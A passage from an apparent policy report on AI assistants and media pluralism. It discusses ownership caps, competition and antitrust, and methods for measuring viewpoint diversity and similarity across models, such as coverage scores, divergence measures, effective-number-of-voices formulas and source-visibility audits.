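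A regulator could calculate the index from ordinary surveys of news habits, without deciding in advance whether assistants compete with newspapers. But when an assistant summarises a local paper's investigation, the regulator would have to decide whether to credit the attention to the paper, the assistant's provider or the company whose model wrote the summary. There is a strong case for crediting the provider and the model's developer, since the index is about who could slant the report, and the paper has no say in how the assistant words it. The result is an upper bound on power rather than a forecast, because real voters discount sources they distrust, and the persuasion experiments found effects that mostly faded within months.

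### Whether more owners bring more views

Ownership caps assume that more owners will offer more views. The economist Peter Steiner gave a reason to doubt this in a 1952 paper on American radio. Suppose 70% of listeners want programme A, 20% want programme B, and everyone listens only to their first choice. Two rival stations will both broadcast A, because half of A's audience is 35% of listeners, while B would attract only 20%. A monopolist with two stations gains no listeners by broadcasting A on both, so it broadcasts A on one and B on the other, and reaches 90% of listeners instead of 70%.

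More competition would eventually get B broadcast, but only once there were four stations. Three stations would each do better by splitting the audience for A, which gives each of them 23% of listeners. A fourth station would choose B, because a quarter of A's audience is only 17.5% of listeners. The result also depends on listeners refusing programmes that aren't their first choice. If fans of B would accept A when nothing else was on, the monopolist could save the cost of B and broadcast only A.

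In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied the American radio mergers that followed the 1996 law. They found that consolidation reduced the number of stations but increased the variety of formats relative to the number of stations, much as Steiner's reasoning predicts. A format is a category such as country music or news talk, so their result does not show that listeners heard a wider range of political views.

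Steiner's stations could broadcast only one programme at a time. An assistant can write a different answer for every user, so a single company could serve supporters and opponents of the tram line equally well, and would have a commercial reason to do so. Rivals that all aim at the largest group of customers may settle on a similar cautious default. On variety alone, Steiner's argument is probably stronger for assistants than it was for radio. It does not address Baker's concern about power, because the monopolist who broadcasts B can also stop broadcasting it, and listeners who want B will then have no other source.

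The two best-known American studies appear to disagree about whether owners use that power. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured the slant of more than 400 daily newspapers. In each paper, they counted phrases that one party in Congress used far more often than the other, such as "death tax" for the tax on inheritances. Slant followed the politics of local readers, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation between papers. Ownership explained far less, and two papers in the same chain were hardly more alike than one would expect from their readers' politics.

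Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain's *Local News and National Politics* (2019) analysed transcripts from 743 television stations in 2017, the year the conservative-leaning Sinclair group bought a set of local stations. Compared with other stations in the same markets, the ones Sinclair bought cut their local political coverage, increased national coverage by about a quarter and moved to the right. The acquired stations also lost a few viewers, so local demand does not explain the change.

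The Sinclair study is the more useful guide for a cap. It compares the same stations before and after a sale, so differences between towns cannot explain the result. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the typical owner, who mostly wants to sell papers. A cap protects against the untypical owner who puts politics ahead of profit, and an average over many chains can hide a few of these. Cost also played a part at Sinclair, because a group can produce a national segment once and show it on all its stations.

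Both findings apply differently to assistants. The newspapers Gentzkow and Shapiro studied differed partly because their towns did, but an assistant isn't tied to one town. Its provider can follow demand by adjusting each answer to the person who asks. The market may then offer many views while each user sees only one they already like. If the provider doesn't adjust its answers, every user gets the same slant, as Sinclair's viewers did from its national segments, and at even lower cost to the provider.

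### Whether competition is enough

Perhaps this market needs no ownership cap, because users can leave an assistant more easily than most newspapers' customers could ever leave a paper. ChatGPT's share of worldwide visits to AI websites fell from about 76% to about 53% within a year, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), and Momentic's figures show that visits to Gemini more than doubled in the year to October. Fortune reports that one in five users has more than one assistant app. Users also react to politics. TechRadar reports that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, though uninstalls later fell back towards the average.

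This argument has already influenced a court. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised online search, chose restrained remedies in 2025, partly because he believed AI could disrupt Google's position. Stucke, an American competition lawyer, argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that Mehta was wrong, because an assistant's answer about recent news can be no better than the search results behind it. A few days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Stucke asked two assistants to compare the killing with the political assassinations of the 1960s. Gemini, which used Google's search engine, wrote eight paragraphs. Meta's assistant, which seemed to have no search engine, wrote two sentences and advised him to check the news.

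Stucke notes that Google has about 90% of general search outside China and receives nine times as many queries a day as its rivals combined. Microsoft's Bing would need 17.5 years to gather the search and click data that Google collects in 13 months. Stucke concludes that rival assistants must either rely on Google or give worse answers about the news, so their success would strengthen Google's monopoly.

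The market figures only partly support him. ChatGPT has kept its lead over Gemini without owning a dominant search engine, and its search feature has grown quickly in Europe. A comparison of two assistants on one question in 2025 is also weak evidence about products that have changed many times since. But the worry about pluralism doesn't depend on Google winning. A market with seven brands could be close to a monopoly in retrieval if the assistants all drew on one company's ranking of the web. A local paper that ranked badly there would disappear from all of them at once, and a user who switched assistants to get a second opinion would get the same sources in new wording.

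Switching also puts pressure on companies only over things users notice. Users can see a higher price, a slow reply or an unpopular contract with the military, but they are much less likely to notice a fact missing from an answer, especially as the experiments found that people could barely tell true claims from false ones. The users who left ChatGPT also did not spread widely across other assistants. On Momentic's figures, ChatGPT and Gemini still have 81% of visits between them.

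Other outlets provide a further check, and the FCC relied on changes in the wider media market when it repealed the television cap. Other outlets can contradict an assistant today, but this check may weaken because assistants draw facts from those outlets and also take readers from them. Stucke warns that Google's AI products reduce what news organisations can spend on reporting.

Stucke's preferred remedy is stronger antitrust law, which he wants American states to pass because Congress seems unable to. Antitrust suits this purpose better now than when Baker criticised it. American courts have accepted in several newspaper cases that competition over content, not just price, deserves protection. A competition authority could use that principle to keep search results available to all assistants on fair terms, or to stop a dominant firm from paying phone makers to install its assistant as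 the default.

Antitrust has limits that Stucke partly concedes. He argues that adding another platform funded by personalised advertising would not restore a healthy exchange of ideas, because such platforms earn money by holding attention. Antitrust law also does not generally punish a company for becoming large by making a better product. If two assistants each fairly won 45% of the market and stayed there, most competition authorities would have no case, even though media law has tried to prevent this kind of concentration of opinion power.

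### What a cap would cost

When the FCC blocked the purchase of a television station, the station stayed on the air under another owner and nobody had to stop watching it. A cap on the use of assistants would restrict users directly, because OpenAI gained its audience from people choosing ChatGPT, not from acquisitions. On Momentic's figures for October, a 30% limit would require ChatGPT to shed about 2.8 billion visits a month. Gemini could absorb only a fifth of them before reaching the limit itself, and the remaining assistants would have to more than double in size to take the rest. To comply, OpenAI would have to turn people away, perhaps with waiting lists or daily quotas, and it would have little reason to improve a service it was not allowed to expand.

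The cost per user would also rise, because developing a model costs the same however many people use it. If a company spends $6 billion a year on development, that comes to $6 per user with a billion users and $20 with 300 million. The total cost per user would rise by a smaller proportion, since the cost of running the model grows with use. The company would have to charge more, show more advertising or train a weaker model. This would probably affect people who rely on the free version first, and they might have more assistants to choose from but less accurate ones.

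Scale creates a further difficulty for a cap that counts brands, because the cheapest way for a small company to serve the leader's surplus users would be to rent the leader's model. The brands' shares would then comply with the law, but most answers would still come from that model. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count models, which would bring licences such as Apple's within the rule. This would hurt users less than a cap on use. Apple would have to find a second supplier or train its own model, which would cost money and lower quality somewhat, but nobody would lose access to Siri.

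A limit on acquisitions and large licences that still allowed companies to grow through popularity would therefore harm users much less than a cap on market share. It would do little about a company that is already dominant. German law addresses that case in broadcasting by letting a broadcaster that has grown too influential keep its audience if it gives part of its schedule to independent producers. An assistant has no schedule, but a provider could let independent organisations control a version of its product, with their own fine-tuning and system prompt. Their independence would depend on how much these changes can alter a model's answers.

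Enforcing the rule also gives the regulator power over speech. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) quotes an expert's warning that case-by-case review will let the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, shake down broadcasters who need his approval. The danger would be greater with assistants, because an AI company could please the government by changing a system prompt within minutes and telling nobody, whereas a broadcaster would have to change its programmes in public view. A fixed threshold, even one as arbitrary as 39%, leaves an official less to bargain with.

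## How to measure viewpoint diversity across models

The six-assistant market in the last section had 4.1 voices counting by brand and 2.1 counting by model. To place the market between those figures, a regulator has to know how similar the assistants' answers are. It can measure this from the outside by asking every assistant the same questions, identifying the views in the answers, comparing the assistants, and giving more weight to those that people use more. Its choices at each step can change the result a good deal.

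### Questions and answers

Agreement between assistants matters for pluralism only when a question has several reasonable answers, such as whether a city should build a tram line. If a regulator asks five assistants when the city council voted on the line, and all five give the correct date, the public loses nothing. A measure that penalized this agreement would give a better score to an assistant that made up a different date.

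The regulator therefore needs a test for what is reasonable. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one from earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues, in which an answer passes if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The popularity criterion suits questions of value. On questions of fact, it would count any widespread mistake as a viewpoint that assistants ought to present, so a regulator would do better to rely on the evidence alone. Many political questions mix fact and value, and the regulator may have to split them. With the tram, for example, evidence can partly settle whether it would reduce traffic, but whether less traffic is worth the price depends on what residents want.

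Questions can come from researchers or from users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues combined 15 questions from a study of political slant with 45 that people in many countries had suggested. *More Is Not More* (2026) draws 100 from a collection of real chatbot conversations and keeps only those that invite an opinion, allow several reasonable positions and make sense on their own. Real queries are probably the better basis for regulation because they reflect what people ask. With either source, the choice of questions matters a lot. Among the eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o4-mini scored best on the political questions and, on one version of the measure, worst on the others. To guard against accusations of picking questions to suit a result, a regulator could publish a selection rule beforehand and then draw questions at random from a large pool.

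A regulator needs to ask each model the same question many times, since a model's wording is usually partly random. If two assistants each favour the tram in 70% of their answers, a regulator that asked each of them once would record a disagreement 42% of the time, even though they behave identically. With 100 answers from each, it could estimate the 70% to within about nine percentage points. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) found that AI-written book reviews stopped adding much new content after about 100 per book, which suggests a similar number for longer answers.

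The next step is to identify the views in the answers. A fixed list of positions is easy to apply but leaves out anything its author did not think of. Majer and colleagues instead split reviews into sentences, used a model to turn each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and used software to group sentences with similar numbers. They then grouped whole reviews by the mix of sentences in each. These groups may reflect subject matter more than opinion, so praise and criticism of the tram's cost could end up together.

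Poole-Dayan and colleagues based their viewpoint categories on how the public voted. Participants wrote down their own views, then voted on whether they agreed with other participants' statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. Residents who oppose the tram because of its cost and those who oppose it because of the noise would form separate groups only if they voted differently. This method takes more money and time than using software, but a regulator could defend the resulting categories more easily in court.

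### Distance from public opinion

Early studies compared models' answers with those of survey respondents. OpinionQA (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) used American surveys, according to *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026). A successor, GlobalOpinionQA, covers many countries. The version in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 multiple-choice questions and 28,763 question-country pairs, each with the percentage of respondents who chose each option.

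The simplest way to compare two sets of percentages is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × the sum over all answers *y* of |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|

Here P(*y*) is the share of people who choose answer *y*, and Q(*y*) is the share of the model's answers that are *y*. The distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10% over three answers and a model that splits 70, 30 and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the third answer, which one person in ten supports.

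The Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to such omissions. It compares both distributions with their average, M:

JS = ½ × the sum of P(*y*) log(P(*y*)/M(*y*)) + ½ × the sum of Q(*y*) log(Q(*y*)/M(*y*))

With logarithms to base 2, Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It is about 0.06 for the model that leaves out the third answer. A model that split its answers 60%, 30% and 10% would have the same total variation distance but a divergence of 0.01. Because 0.06 still looks small, a regulator should list missing answers separately.

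Averages can also hide errors about particular groups. In another example by Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group support a proposal. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would match the overall 50% but be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

The bigger difficulty is that pluralism may require something other than a perfect match with public opinion. If 70% of residents want the tram, and an assistant argues for it to 70% of its users and against it to the other 30%, its distance from public opinion is zero, yet every user has heard only one side. Surveys are more useful to a regulator for showing which views exist and on which questions the public largely agrees. On those questions, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer may reflect the public accurately.

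### Coverage of the range of views

Coverage measures come closer to what a user encounters, because they examine what a single answer contains. An answer has Overton pluralism if it sets out the whole range of reasonable views. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned this into a score:

coverage = number of viewpoints the answer represents ÷ number of reasonable viewpoints on the question

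The OvertonScore comes from a survey of 1,208 Americans, recruited to match the country's population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three of 60 questions and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

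On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that represented the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a mixed position held by about 5% would cover two of the six viewpoints and score 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it raises the score to about 0.66. A regulator should publish both scores because each has a weakness. The unweighted score protects small minorities, but anyone who gets a fringe position recognised as a separate viewpoint can lower every assistant's score. With the weighted score, an answer can do well while ignoring everyone outside the majority.

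Small groups also make the unweighted score unreliable. The 1,208 people answered three questions each, so about 60 people rated the answers to any one question. If 5% of them held a viewpoint, its score depended on the ratings of about three people.

The researchers calculated two reference points that are useful for a whole market. A model that represented exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17 on average. If a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it, the score would be 0.69, compared with an average of 0.39 for single models. The difference of 0.30 measures the gap between what the market offers and what a person who uses one assistant sees.

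An assistant could raise its coverage score by listing every position it could think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with a second ratio, validity, which is the share of the views in an answer that real people support. If residents hold six views on the tram, and an answer gives four of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 0.67 and its validity is 0.8. A fair comparison would also set a common word limit, since a long answer has more room for views but people may not read to the end. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary models tend to write much longer answers than models trained to be concise and pluralistic.

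Coverage also differs from neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores on 15 questions with an earlier study in which people judged models' political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish this pattern, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a bland middle-ground answer can represent hardly anyone's views even if everyone finds it neutral.

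### How alike two assistants are

None of these scores gives the similarity between two assistants, which the regulator needs in order to count voices. Software can compare free-text answers directly by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their size. A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. This method takes little compute and requires no list of views, but it mixes opinion with topic and style. "The city should build the tram line" and "The city should not build the tram line" have opposite meanings but nearly the same words, so they may score as very similar. Two assistants with the same opinion could also score as different if only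 one writes in bullet points.

Comparing coded views avoids this. Suppose one assistant supports the tram in 70% of its answers, another supports it in 50%, and both oppose it in the rest. The total variation distance between them is 0.2, which gives a similarity of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Even this figure can mislead when answers contain more than one view. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examines reports that models give less varied answers after fine-tuning. It finds that much of the apparent loss occurs because the fine-tuned model leaves out irrelevant material and combines several of the base model's answers into one longer reply. Two assistants that both set out every side of the tram debate would score as almost identical, while two that argued for opposite sides would score as very different. Similarity scores measure external pluralism, so a regulator that relied on them alone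 would prefer the second pair, even though users of the first pair are better informed. The regulator therefore has to consider coverage alongside similarity.

Questions of fact require a different comparison. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the problem that accurate models agree simply because both are right. Two assistants that are each correct 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so 82% agreement is what one would expect by chance. An existing measure called error consistency removes this part:

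agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two assistants were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. More than half of each assistant's mistakes would be on questions the other also got wrong.

Goel and colleagues improve on error consistency with a measure they call CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as disagreement rather than agreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options count as nearly the same, even though their top choices differ. If a company does not reveal these probabilities, researchers can calculate CAPA from the chosen answers alone.

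Shared mistakes matter for pluralism because one voice should be able to correct another. Baker's case for competing newsrooms fails if they all miss the same things. A user who checks one assistant against another has little protection when both make the same errors. But CAPA needs a correct answer to each question, so it can't measure whether assistants lean the same way on questions without one, such as the tram.

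### The effective number of voices

Once the regulator has a similarity score for every pair of assistants, it can combine the scores with market shares. Science policy researcher Andy Stirling argued in 2007 that diversity has three general properties. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly they are spread, and disparity is how different they are. A list of brands captures only variety, while the HHI also captures balance but not disparity.

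Ecologists had a similar problem, because most of their indices rated six species of barnacle as just as diverse as six completely different animals. The mathematicians Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), proposed a formula that includes all three properties. Applied to assistants, it is:

effective voices = 1 ÷ the sum over all pairs (*i*, *j*) of share *i* × share *j* × similarity *ij*

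Shares are fractions of 1, and similarity runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The sum includes each assistant paired with itself, at a similarity of 1, and takes every other pair in both orders. It equals the average similarity of two answers picked at random from everything the market delivers. If two random answers are usually alike, the sum is large and the number of voices is small. (Researchers have begun to use the formula on AI output: *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the places that appear in generated images.)

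For two equally used assistants with a similarity of 0.8, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 1) + 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9

Dividing 1 by 0.9 gives about 1.1 voices, so the second assistant adds only about a tenth of a voice. With a similarity of 0, the sum is 0.5 and the market has 2 voices. When all the similarities between different assistants are 0, the formula gives 10,000 divided by the HHI, which is the number of equal firms in the previous section.

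In the six-assistant market, three products with 40, 15 and 10% of use share one model. The result depends on how alike those three are, and on how alike the competitors are:

| Similarity among the three that share a model | Similarity between all other pairs | Effective voices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The last row shows that similarity between competitors can reduce diversity more than licences do. If assistants with unrelated models were already half alike, the six brands would count as fewer than 1.5 voices.

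Merging two identical assistants into one entry also leaves the formula's result unchanged, so a company could not make a market seem more diverse by launching its existing assistant under five names. This is useful in a market where anyone can rent a model. The FCC's Diversity Index, which used equal weights, lacked this protection.

Including similarity can reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold give an example using counts of six butterfly species in an Ecuadorian rainforest. If every species counts as wholly distinct, the treetops have about 3.7 effective species and the lower forest about 3.2. But most of the butterflies in the treetops belong to one genus. If species in the same genus count as half alike, the treetops fall to 2.4 and the lower forest only to 2.8. Similarly, a country with many assistants that share one model could rank above a country with a few unrelated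 ones when similarity is ignored, and below it when similarity is included.

The formula with pairs is one member of a family. The general version has a setting, *q*, for how much weight common kinds receive:

effective voices = (the sum over *i* of *pᵢ* × *oᵢ*^(*q* − 1))^(1 ÷ (1 − *q*))

In this version, *pᵢ* is the share of assistant *i*, and *oᵢ* is the average similarity between it and a randomly chosen answer in the market. The pairs calculation corresponds to *q* = 2. If the six assistants had nothing in common, the market would have 6 voices at *q* = 0, where rare voices count as much as common ones, 4.1 at *q* = 2, and 2.5 when *q* is so large that only the largest assistant matters. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the whole curve. Results for higher values of *q* are more relevant to a regulator concerned with opinion power, because they are most sensitive to a dominant assistant.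 Results near *q* = 0 show whether small alternatives still exist. *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (2022) splits the index into the number of kinds, their evenness and their similarity, which would help a regulator see why a figure had changed.

### The similarity scale and three baselines

The weak point of the calculation is the scale used to convert distance into similarity. Suppose two equally used assistants take different positions on half of the contested questions, so the distance between them is 0.5. The regulator could subtract the distance from 1, or use a conversion suggested by Leinster and Cobbold, in which similarity is *e* to the power of (−*u* × distance). The constant *u* sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

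| Conversion | Similarity | Effective voices |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, *u* = 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Exponential, *u* = 1 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
| 1 − distance | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Exponential, *u* = 4 | 0.14 | 1.8 |

The same answers thus yield anything from barely more than one voice to nearly two. To the objection that this is subjective, Leinster and Cobbold reply that diversity is subjective, because it depends on which characteristics one considers important, and that ignoring similarity makes the extreme assumption that different kinds have nothing in common. That is a good answer for ecologists, who can publish several curves. But a media regulator may have to defend one number against a company's lawyers, and the court in the Prometheus case criticized arbitrary weights.

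Baselines make the scale less arbitrary, and every comparison needs three of them.

Asking a model the same questions again shows how much its answers vary by chance. If an assistant takes the same position on 90% of questions when the regulator repeats them, then 90% agreement with a rival means the two assistants differ no more than the first differs from itself.

Licensed products should be compared with a model from an unrelated developer, which shows how much competitors normally differ. If Siri's answers differed from Gemini's as much as Claude's do, there would be a good case for counting Siri as a separate voice. If they differed no more than Gemini's own answers do from one day to the next, Siri would not add a voice to the market, even though it is a separate brand.

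A sample of people shows how much disagreement there is to represent. Majer and colleagues excluded 500 human reviews of each book when forming their groups, so that they could compare equal numbers of new human and AI-written texts. Without this comparison, a model might seem narrow only because any small sample misses rare views. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) also uses human responses as its standard, but compares each one with the models' output without first dividing the responses into categories.

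The regulator could also use the baselines to set the ends of the similarity scale, with 1 for the level at which an assistant agrees with itself and 0 for the level at which two randomly chosen people agree. Suppose an assistant agrees with itself on 90% of questions, two people agree on 50%, and two rival assistants agree on 82%. The rivals' agreement is 32 points above the 50% baseline, out of a possible 40, so their similarity is 0.8. If they were the whole market, with equal shares, it would have 1.1 voices. A figure of 2 would mean that the market is as diverse as two randomly chosen people, which a judge can understand and a company can check. Choosing the end points still requires judgement, but the regulator can do it before it knows the results.

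### Where measurements go wrong

Multiple-choice surveys are easy to score, but few users ask an assistant to choose between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". Majer and colleagues object that such formats leave out how people frame an opinion and which considerations decide it. The format also affects the result. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between the probability a model assigns to the first word of each option, the answers it gives over repeated runs, and the percentages it states when asked how opinion divides. These three measures can differ, and all of them may depend on the wording and order of the options. A regulator should therefore ask each question in several wordings and treat a difference between two assistants as real only if it is larger than the difference rewording makes within a single assistant.

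The way a regulator counts refusals can reverse the conclusion it draws from the same data. If one assistant declines to answer 60 questions out of 100 and agrees with a rival on the other 40, the two agree 100% of the time if the regulator drops refusals, but only 40% if it counts a refusal as a position. Reporting both figures is safer, since users also learn something from a refusal. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes work by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi that maps which political views a model will express and which it refuses to. They found that the width of this range is separate from the model's average political position, so two assistants could both average out in the centre while one refused far more.

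Brantner and colleagues' test of AI search engines showed that language also makes viewpoint diversity harder to measure. An assistant could offer a wide range of views in English and a narrow one in Irish, and a test in English alone would miss this. But translation can slightly change a question's meaning, so the people in the baseline sample should answer in each language too.

Using models to code or grade thousands of answers saves a lot of money but can introduce the bias that the regulator wants to detect. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a larger Llama model from Meta was right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with known answers,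 the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Choosing a judge from a different company does not solve this, because a judge can also favor similar models from other companies.

Nie and colleagues tested whether models can count and identify opinions in debates on 100 controversial topics. The models overestimated the number of distinct viewpoints and misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point to the other side before arguing against it. Both errors would distort a pluralism score. For example, "the tram is expensive, but it will pay for itself" supports the tram, and a model used as a judge will rate a one-sided text as balanced if it reads that sentence as opposition.

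Model judges are still useful for a first pass. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a model whose predicted ratings ranked the eight systems in almost the same order as human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That figure measures agreement on the order, not on the scores themselves, and the model worked from examples of existing human ratings. The regulator would therefore need people to check a random sample each time, especially of views that the judge may not know well.

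Standard tests use an account with no history, but many users have told their assistant something about themselves. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks online discussions into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs, so an audit with blank accounts would probably overstate the range of views that people encounter.

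Personalisation can also raise the effective number of voices while narrowing the range of views each user sees. If an assistant gives supporters of the tram only arguments for it and opponents only arguments against it, two answers picked at random from the market will often differ, so the formula will give a higher figure for diversity. The regulator can detect this with test accounts that state different beliefs. It would then report the range of views each account receives alongside the figure for the market.

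Results also go out of date because providers can change system prompts quickly. A score from March may describe a product that no longer exists in April. The regulator should record the date and any version number, keep some questions the same in every round, and repeat part of the test unannounced. It should test the product that the public uses, because the developer API for the same model may lack the system prompt, the search feature or both.

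### The source-visibility audit

A regulator without the budget for surveys and statistical work could begin with a simpler audit of which sources assistants show. The Media and Journalism Research Center proposed one in a May 2026 study by Dragomir. A coordinating body writes a standard set of queries on subjects such as elections, local government, courts, public health and minority communities. Auditors put these queries to all the main assistants at regular intervals, in every major national language and in minority languages where relevant.

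For each answer, they record whether it cites sources and whether the links work. They classify the sources as media, government, academic, commercial or written by users, and note whether local outlets and public broadcasters are among them. They also record whether the answer encourages the user to consult the original sources and whether it contains errors or misleading omissions.

The audit is meant to find patterns across many answers, not to certify each one as true. Dragomir treats it as a warning sign if an assistant regularly cites the government but seldom independent media on disputed policies, favours publishers that have licensing deals with its provider, or uses English sources for questions in another language. In his example, an assistant correctly summarises what parliament passed yesterday but cites only a government press release. The summary would get full marks on an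 accuracy test, although the reader learns nothing of the opposition's reaction. Alongside the audit, publishers would report in a short, confidential survey whether they have signed licences, blocked the software that collects their pages, or received any visitors from assistants.

Dragomir sorts the evidence that a regulator might want into three tiers, according to how much an outsider can observe:

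| Tier | What it includes | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: observable | Which assistants people use, the sources they show, which publishers have licences or block collection, effects on publishers' traffic | Audits, surveys and public information, starting now |
| 2: partly observable | Ownership, partnerships, dependence on other companies' models and computing power, public contracts | Cooperation with competition and procurement authorities |
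| 3: mostly hidden | Full training data, internal decisions about fine-tuning, confidential contracts | New legal duties to disclose and submit to audits |

He argues that regulators should start with the first tier rather than wait for the third. This is sensible because many failures of pluralism are visible in the answers, whatever their cause. But the proposal is untested. The study describes how seven countries, including Germany, India and the United States, could collect the data, but it has not collected any.

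An audit of sources cannot replace an analysis of views. An answer might cite five newspapers that all support the tram, or a single official report that sets out every objection to it. A source audit would still show more than some existing indicators. Coimisiún na Meán, for example, defines diversity of exposure as the extent to which a range of content is discoverable and accessible, and a local paper can be both without appearing in an assistant's answer.

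Auditors could use the same queries to measure both sources and views if they saved the full text of the answers and coded it for both. Anyone could then collect the material needed to calculate the similarities in the effective number of voices. The weights depend on how many political questions people ask each assistant, which outsiders can't collect, so a regulator would probably need a legal power to make providers report it.

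## How far competing assistants differ in the views they give

The number of voices in a market depends partly on how similar competitors' answers are. Studies comparing many companies' models seem to conflict. Models from rival companies resemble each other closely in open-ended writing and often make the same mistakes on exam questions, but their descriptions of politicians differ by country, by language and to some extent by company.

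### Open-ended answers

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto. They collected 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings. Answers to the same question from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

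Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated questions are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format. They instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so two models could score near the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range without sharing any ideas.

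Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and used another model to label what each answer compared time to. This is firmer evidence because it counts ideas. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%. But the answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. To tell whether the models are narrower than the public, researchers would need to know how often people choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people, but did not use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

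Majer and colleagues compared book reviews by five models with reviews that people had posted by 2017, before chatbots were common. They sorted each book's reviews into five groups. Human reviews covered 4.9 of these on average, while each model's reviews covered only 1.4 to 2.1. This shows that each model is narrow, but not that they all say the same thing, because two models that each cover two groups might cover different ones. The models' star ratings did differ. A small version of GPT-4.1 gave the books an average of 4.1 stars and Gemini 2.5 gave them 3.4, compared with 3.5 from people.

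Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found similar narrowness in leading models. They asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. None of these answers is wrong, but if assistants are as narrow on public questions, everyone who asks about tram lines may read about the same two or three cities.

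### Facts and mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a second collection of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13%. After the correction for chance described in the previous section, the figures become 0.40 and 0.34, so the two results are closer than the raw percentages suggest. If every pair in the six-assistant market had a similarity of 0.4, the market would have 1.8 voices instead of 4.1. This is only an illustration, because the 0.4 comes from mistakes on exam questions rather than from political views.

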